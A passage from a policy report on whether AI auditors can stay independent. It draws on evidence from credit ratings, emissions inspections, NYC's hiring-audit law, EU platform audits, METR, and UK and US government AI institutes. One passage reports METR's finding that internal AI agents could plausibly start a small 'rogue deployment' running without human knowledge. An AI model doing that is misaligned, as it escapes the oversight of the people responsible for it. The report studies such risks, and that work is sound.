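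*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a different account of the same history, finding that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, compared with agencies paid by investors. That would mean S&P's higher ratings were better informed. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company may tell more to an agency it has hired. An AI auditor needs inside information too, but a law can require a developer to give that information to an auditor it did not choose.

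Investors who pay for ratings can also bias them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants tilted their ratings to suit the position their investor client held. The bias shrank when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

### What competition does to car inspections

Many American states let private garages test cars' exhaust emissions. The driver chooses the garage, pays the fee and usually wants a pass, while other people breathe the pollution. Since the state often fixes the price, garages can compete for customers by being lenient instead.

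*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, which is a rare direct measurement of the risk labelled d in the model. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by only about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93 percent of cars passed, each extra rival led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that it would otherwise have failed.

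Two further comparisons suggest that leniency was the cause. Nearby rivals had no such effect on stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. The effect was also concentrated among older cars, whose test results mechanics could manipulate more easily.

The effects were much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. About half the markets studied had only one. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, examined over 15 million inspections of older vehicles, including in 13 markets where the government let in more firms. When a competitor arrived, the share of cars passing the emissions test at existing stations rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so those stations rejected about half as many cars. Measured pollution in those markets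 rose by about 20 percent.

The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Barahona and colleagues found the largest jump when a monopoly ended, and later rivals added little. New York's market was already crowded, so one more garage hardly mattered. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many competitors, they also found almost no effect, despite clear signs of cheating there.

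In Chile, drivers pay for the test whether or not the station has a competitor, but a new competitor lets them go elsewhere.

The Chilean pattern gives reason to doubt that more auditors will mean better audits. Frontier AI currently has so few qualified auditors that a developer unhappy with one has few credible alternatives. If the pattern carried over, the first new competitors would weaken auditors' independence the most. The comparison has limits, because journalists, insurers and rival laboratories would study a frontier AI audit closely, whereas outsiders rarely read an emissions certificate. But it suggests that legislators should settle how developers choose auditors before many more auditors enter the market.

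Car inspections also show a problem with thresholds. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the new limits took effect. The number of test results also dropped sharply right at the limit. AI developers' safety frameworks rely on thresholds too. If an auditor reports a score just below one, readers should ask how many times the auditor ran the test and who decided which run counted.

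### Is the problem the choice or the payment?

Clothing brands and other buyers often require audits of working conditions in their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit, and sometimes the supplier does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

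This evidence is broad but weaker than the bond study, because the researchers could not compare two simultaneous audits of the same factory with different payers. Factories that pay for their own audits may also differ from other factories in ways that are hard to measure. For example, a well-run factory might volunteer to pay because it expects a good result.

Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. A returning auditor may look in the same places as last time, or may have come to like the managers. A different payment model would not stop auditors from growing close to the people they audit. Maurice Chiodo has a similar worry about auditors who work inside AI companies. He told Krywko that they would get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks,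 and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become friends.

In most industries the company that pays the auditor also chooses it, so the effects of choosing and paying are hard to separate in field studies. Even a well-known experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed both at once. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes a behavioural experiment that separated them. Participants acted as auditors who received imperfect information about a supplier and had to report on it. Those whom the supplier had both chosen and paid were more lenient, especially when the information looked bad, but those whom it had only paid were not.

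In the laboratory experiment, auditors chosen by the supplier did not convince themselves that it was better than it was. They seem to have been returning the favour of being chosen, so training auditors to weigh evidence objectively might not help much. An experiment can't reproduce years of fees and social contact, so it doesn't show that payment never matters. But the result agrees with the evidence from Chile, and it suggests that a developer could keep paying for its audits with much less risk if somebody else picked the auditor.

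Illinois lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the White House accord leaves the choice of auditor to the company. Standard-setters have concentrated on banning fees that depend on the audit's result. That rule is sensible, but an auditor on a flat fee still knows that the company will decide whether to renew its contract.

### Do reputation, liability and repeat business keep auditors honest?

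Defenders of the auditee-pays model reply that an auditor has nothing to sell except its credibility. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes how rating agencies argued that their business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee could be worth risking it. The paper then cites several studies, including the one of S&P's switch, that found the payment model affects ratings anyway.

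Reputation works best when mistakes come to light quickly and everyone can see who made them. A warning that a company may go bankrupt within a year meets both conditions, which may be why consulting fees made no difference in the study of distressed companies. Frontier AI audits often meet neither condition. Weak safeguards against biological misuse might go unnoticed for years because nobody competent tried to get past them. The developer might fix them quietly, and the evidence that the auditor knew would be in confidential files. Whistleblowers and public incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in raise the chance of exposure, but an auditor could reasonably expect most softened findings to stay hidden.

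Whether reputation encourages an auditor to be strict or lenient also depends on whose approval the auditor needs. In Chile, pass rates started rising at least two quarters before the new competitor opened, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes. An AI developer will want an auditor with a reputation for strictness only if its own audience demands one. An insurer, or a bank choosing an AI supplier, might do so if it could tell a demanding audit from a superficial one, but few could at present.

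Legal liability can deter auditors from issuing false reports, but only if an injured person can sue the auditor and prove that its carelessness contributed to the harm. After the Irregular incidents, Martin found that questions about legal liability remained unanswered, even though the break-ins had identifiable victims. A firm also cannot lose more than it has. If a start-up with $20 million in assets overlooks a fault that leads to $1 billion in damage, it loses only $20 million. Large accounting firms have more to lose, which is a point in their favour. Insurance weakens the deterrent for firms of any size, unless the insurer charges careless auditors more or refuses to cover them.

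Repeat business can make an auditor stricter or more lenient. An auditor that expects to serve many companies for decades would lose all that future work if it were exposed, so L is large. But if it expects decades of fees from one company, V is large and the temptation to be lenient grows. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, by Short and Toffel, reviews studies from several industries and reports that monitors are more lenient when they have a long relationship with the company or a chance to sell it other services. Changing the auditor every few years would reduce V, although each new team would need time to learn how the developer works.

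New firms deserve particular attention because many AI auditors are new. Bennett and colleagues found that nearby competition affected the pass rates of first-year stations in New York several times as strongly as those of established stations. About three-quarters of new stations closed within two years, so many would not have lasted long enough to benefit from a good reputation. A start-up auditor with eight months of cash left faces similar pressure when its largest client objects to a draft report. An established firm with many other clients is under less pressure, as long as the partner who signs the report will not lose a bonus or promotion if the client leaves.

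## What did the first mandatory algorithm audits deliver?

Two laws have already made companies hire auditors for their algorithms, and the results are more direct evidence about AI auditors than bond ratings or car inspections. New York City's law on hiring tools has led to few published audits and very little enforcement. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for-profit auditors gave nearly every large platform a negative opinion, though critics say the auditors avoided the hardest questions.

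### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has applied since July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, but only if the employer relies heavily on the result. The city's rules define heavy reliance as using nothing else, giving the result more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule human judgement. The law does not cover an employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight.

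An independent auditor must have tested a covered tool for bias within the past year. The employer has to post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" who had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The definition does not mention qualifications or consulting work, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

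The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

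Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's own example, with about 2,600 applicants, has 23 ratios, and only one is below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2 percent) and 52.2 percent of white men, a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more of those women, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as Native American women do here. This avoids drawing conclusions from tiny samples, but it often leaves the smallest minorities out of the results.

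For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group scored above the median. This can hide a large disparity if the employer only interviews the top candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. Women's rate is 0.92 times men's. But if only the top 100 scorers get interviews, and they are 65 men and 35 women, women's interview rate is only 0.54 times men's.

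### Few employers published an audit

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 reports and 13 notices (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers such as warehouses and restaurants.

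A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use a covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders could not check these answers, because coverage depends on how much weight an employer says it gives the software's score. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses identical software.

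The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers probably withheld some of the worst ones. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. An unfavourable report could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the city could fine an employer at most about $547,500 a year for hiding one.

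For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to put an audit like the city's example in the 53 percent.

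### How good were the audits?

Missing data made many of the results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 25 applicants did not give their sex. Without those 25, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.8. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 125, or 32 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If it selected all 25 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.04.

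Under this method, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. This worst case assumes that every missing applicant belongs to the group in question. If the missing applicants instead had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28 percent.

Some audits provided almost no information about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. In another audit's test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

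Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts involved with the law for *Auditing Work* between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well. Auditors often struggled to get data because the software vendor held it and the law places duties only on the employer. One client had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because about half the US population is.

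Auditors could easily have skewed results to please a client. One told Groves and colleagues that auditors acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results," but said they would never do so themselves. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, auditors may also leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the choice.

The people interviewed disagreed on what an auditor should do. Some carried out audits, while others prepared clients for them, advised clients on reducing bias or certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Some thought giving advice was incompatible with independence, but others sold it alongside audits, and two said it paid better than the audit. A few employers had another department of their company do the audit, although the rules forbid the auditor to have an employment relationship with the employer.

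### The state audits the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." The comptroller's auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to the city's helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

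The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned matters such as audit quality, auditors' independence and whether the employer had posted the results properly. The city had technical experts who could have helped with the reviews, but the department largely did not use them.

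The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to start looking for violations itself, so it may keep seeing little evidence of them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

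### Narrow scope, weak enforcement or lenient auditors?

The law's narrow scope is probably the main reason there were so few audits. Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow definition partly to lobbying by vendors and large employers. Most of the employers that answered the follow-up questions said they were exempt, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also concludes that the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. But the narrow scope can't explain why employers who accepted that the law applied to them published poor audits or none.

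Weak enforcement is a better explanation for the missing reports. An employer with a bad result had good reason to hide it and faced little risk of a fine. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some employers may have stopped using the tools. Stricter enforcement would help, but inspectors would still struggle to prove how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

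There is less evidence that auditors were lenient because clients paid them. More than half of the published audits contained a ratio that could embarrass the client. When employers hid bad results, the auditor had evidently reported them to the employer. Calculating a ratio also leaves less room for leniency than judging whether a frontier model is safe.

Still, the incentive model predicts some of what researchers found. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed" various standards even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor reported a failure. Leniency, low standards or clients hiding their failures could explain this. But even honest auditors might produce meaningless test data without agreed methods, so better pay arrangements alone would not have fixed these audits.

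### Europe's yearly platform audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to society. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with all its DSA duties, from explaining why it removed a post to assessing whether its service could harm elections.

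The Digital Services Act's independence rules are much stricter than New York's. The auditor cannot sell the company related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and it cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Its fee cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor, and EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the company must also verify that the auditor is capable and independent. The company has a conflict of interest in both tasks.

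Large accounting and consulting firms won much of the DSA work. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Smaller specialists did most of the New York audits. When Groves and colleagues did their interviews, the management consultancies that offered DSA audits were not doing any under Local Law 144.

The first reports came out in late 2024 and were mostly negative. According to *From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, every service except Wikipedia, 18 of 19, received either an adverse opinion, for broad failures, or a qualified one, for specific failures. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, 2026). Two of the 23, Temu and XNXX, had not published their reports with the others.

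A platform receives a negative overall opinion if it fails a single duty, even if it meets all the others. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that negative conclusions fell from 11 percent to 6 percent between the two rounds, while fully positive conclusions rose from 72 percent to 79 percent. These figures appear to count conclusions on individual duties. If a platform had 50 duties and a 6 percent chance of failing each one independently, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

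The improvement may mean that platforms fixed the problems auditors had identified, that they learned what paperwork the auditors wanted, or that auditors became more lenient with returning clients. Two rounds of audits are too few to tell which. Content moderation drew the most negative conclusions in the second round, and KPMG also lists terms and conditions, systems for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports as continuing problems.

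### What the European auditors left out

Critics worried more about what the auditors examined than about how often platforms failed. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes unjustified gaps in the audits, a reluctance to interpret the law, and little meaningful assessment of systemic risks, especially those from recommendation algorithms. Some audit reports also measured platforms against benchmarks the platforms had set themselves, which has the same weakness as checking AI developers against their own promises.

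Auditors struggled to verify even basic facts. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how auditors of 19 services checked the platforms' transparency data and found significant problems. Systemic risks are even harder to audit, because harm to an election can't be measured the way complaint response times can. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) point out that these risks range from the spread of illegal content to effects on elections and gender-based violence, and they compare the quantitative and qualitative methods an auditor might need.

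Auditors generally held back in areas the European Commission was already investigating, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). But X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave X negative conclusions even on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Commission was investigating. X then hired a different auditor for the second round. Of the 19 services audited twice, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

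X may have changed auditors to punish FTI for its honesty, or for other reasons, such as price. The second audit covered a different period, from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, so even a milder report would not prove that the new auditor was more lenient.

Sixteen of the 18 services with negative opinions in the first round kept their auditors, which weakens the claim that companies dismiss auditors who criticise them. A negative opinion may have done an auditor little harm because almost every platform got one. Auditors could also criticise a complaints form without much risk to the relationship, whereas a finding that a platform had mishandled systemic risks could support a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Auditors therefore had the most reason to soften their conclusions on systemic risks, where critics also found the audits weakest. But the duties on systemic risks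 are also the vaguest and hardest to audit, so money was not necessarily the cause.

### Comparing the two regimes

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU, Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Employers whose hiring tools meet a narrow definition | Platforms and search engines that the Commission designates |
| Who chooses and pays | The employer or vendor | The platform |
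| What the auditor reports | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios, with no pass mark | A conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion |
| What researchers could find | 44 reports in about 16 months | Reports for all 19 services in the first round |
| Adverse findings | A ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of published audits | Negative opinions for 18 of 19 services, then 19 of 23 |
| Main weakness | Employers can decide they are exempt or hide the report | Shallow checks of systemic risk |

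The European results are evidence against the most sweeping objection to for-profit auditors, that a firm will never criticise a company that chooses and pays it. They also show how much a law's design matters. The Commission publishes a list of the platforms it has designated, so a platform can't quietly decide that it is exempt, and anyone can see whose report is missing. Auditors must also reach a conclusion on each duty, which makes it harder to hide a failure in general praise.

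New York's results are better evidence about employers than about auditors. Employers could hide unfavourable reports, so the published audits are not a fair sample of what auditors found. If the city kept a database of every completed audit, including unpublished ones, researchers could check whether auditors who also sell consulting report fewer low ratios. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit their audits to a public database.

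Neither regime can show whether nonprofits would have done better, because neither had a comparison group of nonprofit auditors. Even if one platform had hired a nonprofit and received a harsher report, the reason might have been that the platform had more problems. A fair test would have a for-profit firm and a nonprofit audit the same service for the same period, with the same access and budget. For the DSA, the most revealing comparison would be of their conclusions on systemic risk, where the auditor has the most discretion and the client has the most to lose.

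## What do nonprofit and government auditors do better, and where do they fall short?

Nonprofit auditors have no shareholders who profit from keeping a client happy, and government auditors do not need clients. Both can still come under pressure. A nonprofit such as METR depends on donors for money and on AI companies for access, while the US government's testing centre has lost two directors this year and stopped publishing its research. Nobody has compared different kinds of auditor on the same AI system, so the evidence comes from a few months of experience at frontier developers and from older industries.

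### Why a ban on sharing profits might build trust

A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that this ban is useful where buyers cannot judge what they are getting, a problem he called contract failure. For example, someone who pays an organisation to deliver food to a famine on another continent will never see whether it arrived. The owner of a company could deliver half the food and keep the money saved. A charity's managers could also deliver half, but would gain much less because they could not legally keep the money.

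Nursing homes are a common test of the theory, since families find it hard to judge the care a frail relative receives. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (2009). Every statistically significant difference favoured the nonprofit homes in 40 studies and the for-profit homes in three. The rest had mixed results. The nonprofit advantage seems real on average, but many nonprofit homes were no better than for-profit ones.

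The theory fits AI audits best when donors pay for them, because neither the donors nor the public can easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. It fits less well when the developer pays, because a developer can often judge an audit's quality and may prefer a worse one. The ban on sharing profits gives a nonprofit auditor less reason to cut corners, but the auditor may still want to please whoever pays.

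The earlier model of the conflict shows the limits of the ban. In its first example, honesty cost the auditor $3 million on average, and softening the report cost $2 million. Suppose a nonprofit's managers care only 40 percent as much about income as an owner would, because they can't keep it. Honesty then costs them the equivalent of $1.2 million, which is less than the $2 million cost of softening. But if they also care only 40 percent as much about the income they would lose through exposure, the cost of softening falls to $0.8 million, and softening is again the cheaper choice. So the ban works only if the staff have something besides income to lose, such as their reputations or a mission they believe in.

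Hansmann also recognised that nonprofits grow more slowly when demand rises suddenly, because they cannot sell shares.

### Who funds the nonprofits?

METR relies mainly on donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

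These rules are strict about salaries and gifts from the laboratories, but investors in AI companies can still donate. METR also has to keep raising money from donors, and in its November 2025 progress report it sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026 (METR, 2025).

Transluce, the nonprofit laboratory that found models adapting to who the user seems to be, also relies on donations. Krywko identifies its leader as Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Transluce can do studies like the one on user adaptation largely by prompting models, so it needs much less cooperation from developers than METR does to review a confidential risk report. This makes it harder for a company to punish Transluce for a bad result, but it also limits what Transluce can find out.

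AVERI promotes audits and writes standards for them. Its co-founder, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. He said in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits itself, though it has since planned some pilot projects. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal. The full $13 million would pay for 14 staff for two years, at about $464,000 per person per year including overheads.

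AVERI's rules on donations are looser than METR's. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its donors include several current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives, and that no donor provides most of its money. Another donor is AIUC, the start-up that sells insurance and certificates for AI agents and would benefit if more companies had to buy audits. Five AI companies have also offered AVERI free use of their models. These ties would be a serious problem for an auditor, but they matter less for a think tank whose proposals anyone can read and criticise. However, AVERI's standards could still affect which firms get audit work.

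Apollo Research no longer belongs in this group because it converted in 2026 to a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders and pay them profits. The directors of such a company must weigh its stated social purpose against shareholders' financial interests, but outsiders usually can't enforce that duty. In Delaware, where many of these companies register, generally only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so this legal status is little evidence that an organisation can act as an independent check.

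Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a conflict-of-interest policy and argues that evaluators should model themselves on larger, well-established industries. Apollo published these norms two months before it announced its conversion to a for-profit. It may well keep them, but its investors will now have an interest in how strictly it applies them.

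### What a nonprofit will do to keep its access

The best evidence of pressure on a nonprofit AI auditor comes from METR itself. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down.

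The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the final version, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But the report lists the concessions METR made. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. Companies could redact that information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

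METR says it made these choices partly because it needed good working relationships with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is often good practice. Letting a company withdraw without telling readers is more worrying, because they would never learn if a fifth company had withdrawn after METR found a serious flaw.

The earlier model produces the same pressure if V stands for the value of future access instead of future profit. A nonprofit that loses access to a leading developer may lose its best research, its influence and the reason donors support it. METR couldn't replace its access to Anthropic or OpenAI, just as a small commercial auditor may be unable to replace its largest client.

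METR has nevertheless criticised a company on which it depends. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and cited earlier research showing that people answer such surveys badly. Anthropic still gave METR more access afterwards.

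A second weakness of nonprofit auditors is their small size. A nonprofit that holds secrets from several laboratories is an attractive target for thieves, but has to protect them with a small fraction of a laboratory's budget. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use AI models at METR's expense, and in May they searched its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point left open by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

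### Are METR's people too close to the laboratories?

In September 2026 the dispute over METR turned to its staff. METR had helped investigate the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, and critics pointed out that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies.

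A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR also repeated that it takes no money from frontier laboratories. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small, and that former laboratory employees were well suited to evaluating models.

The reply about timing is reasonable but incomplete. Accounting rules generally bar people from auditing a company if their spouse is one of its directors. An auditor whose spouse became a director only after the audit ended would not clearly break that rule, but readers might want to know whether the spouse and the company were already discussing the job. The marriage is a much stronger reason to keep that investigator off any future work on OpenAI.

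Critics also objected to METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe. That belief doesn't disqualify an auditor, since someone who thought AI was harmless would have a bias too. Funding is a more specific concern, because an auditor whose donors mostly fear catastrophe may feel pressure to report alarming results, much as investor-paid ratings tended to favor what the investors wanted.

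METR's recent work is not simply alarmist. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it reviewed were low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) makes the harshest case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Some of it relies on METR's own disclosures, such as its strong social ties to AI company employees and its use of a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges also argues that METR is not financially independent because it accepts free use of AI models worth millions of dollars. METR would probably find it hard to do its research without that access, but a public body or a common fund could buy it at the market price.

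Gyges also traces money to METR from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded a programme at the research organisation RAND, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the funders expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. The connection is a good reason for METR to disclose its funders' interests in AI companies, but it is weak evidence that anybody influenced METR's findings.

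### Britain's institute

A government auditor can avoid many of these problems. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't have to please clients or donors, and its staff can have security clearances. A legislature can also give it the power to demand evidence that it would otherwise have to ask for.

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 without legal authority to demand access to models. In April 2024, Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* that several leading developers had not yet let the institute test their models before release, despite promises to cooperate. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. Companies have reasons to cooperate with a competent public laboratory, such as free expertise and a good relationship with the government, but they can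 back out of a promise more easily than a legal duty.

The institute has far more money than any nonprofit evaluator, but ministers decide what it works on. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country and improve its services has reasons to avoid embarrassing them, though nothing suggests that this agreement influenced the institute's tests.

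### Political pressure on the American centre

The American centre has had a much harder year. In 2026 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press via ABC News, 8 November 2026) reports that it had no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

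Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

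Reuters' earlier article *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) supports part of this story. On 12 October, it relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That is plausible, because an evaluator who discovers a dangerous ability needs to quickly reach the people who can act on it.

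Reporting lines could still create a conflict of interest. Suppose CAISSI discovered that a model the administration was promoting to foreign governments could help criminals attack power stations. Its staff would have to report this to the officials whose policy it threatened. Those officials might act on it immediately, or they might decide not to tell the public.

Whether CAISSI publishes its results matters more than where it sits in the government. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. There is no direct evidence that anyone changed a finding. But even good tests give the public no assurance if they are secret, and outsiders cannot check whether politics affected the results.

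The British and American cases suggest that public money is not enough to make an auditor independent. A government auditor would be better protected if it had a director with a fixed term, a budget set for several years and a legal duty to publish. Many countries already protect their national audit offices in similar ways.

### Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different arrangement, in which every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026). Besides testing finished models, the evaluators would help assess how the company trained them, check whether it kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

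Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings it merely disliked. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety." That goes too far, because no sensible plan would let an auditor publish instructions for getting past a model's biological safeguards. But "proprietary" is so broad that a company could apply it to almost any embarrassing number.

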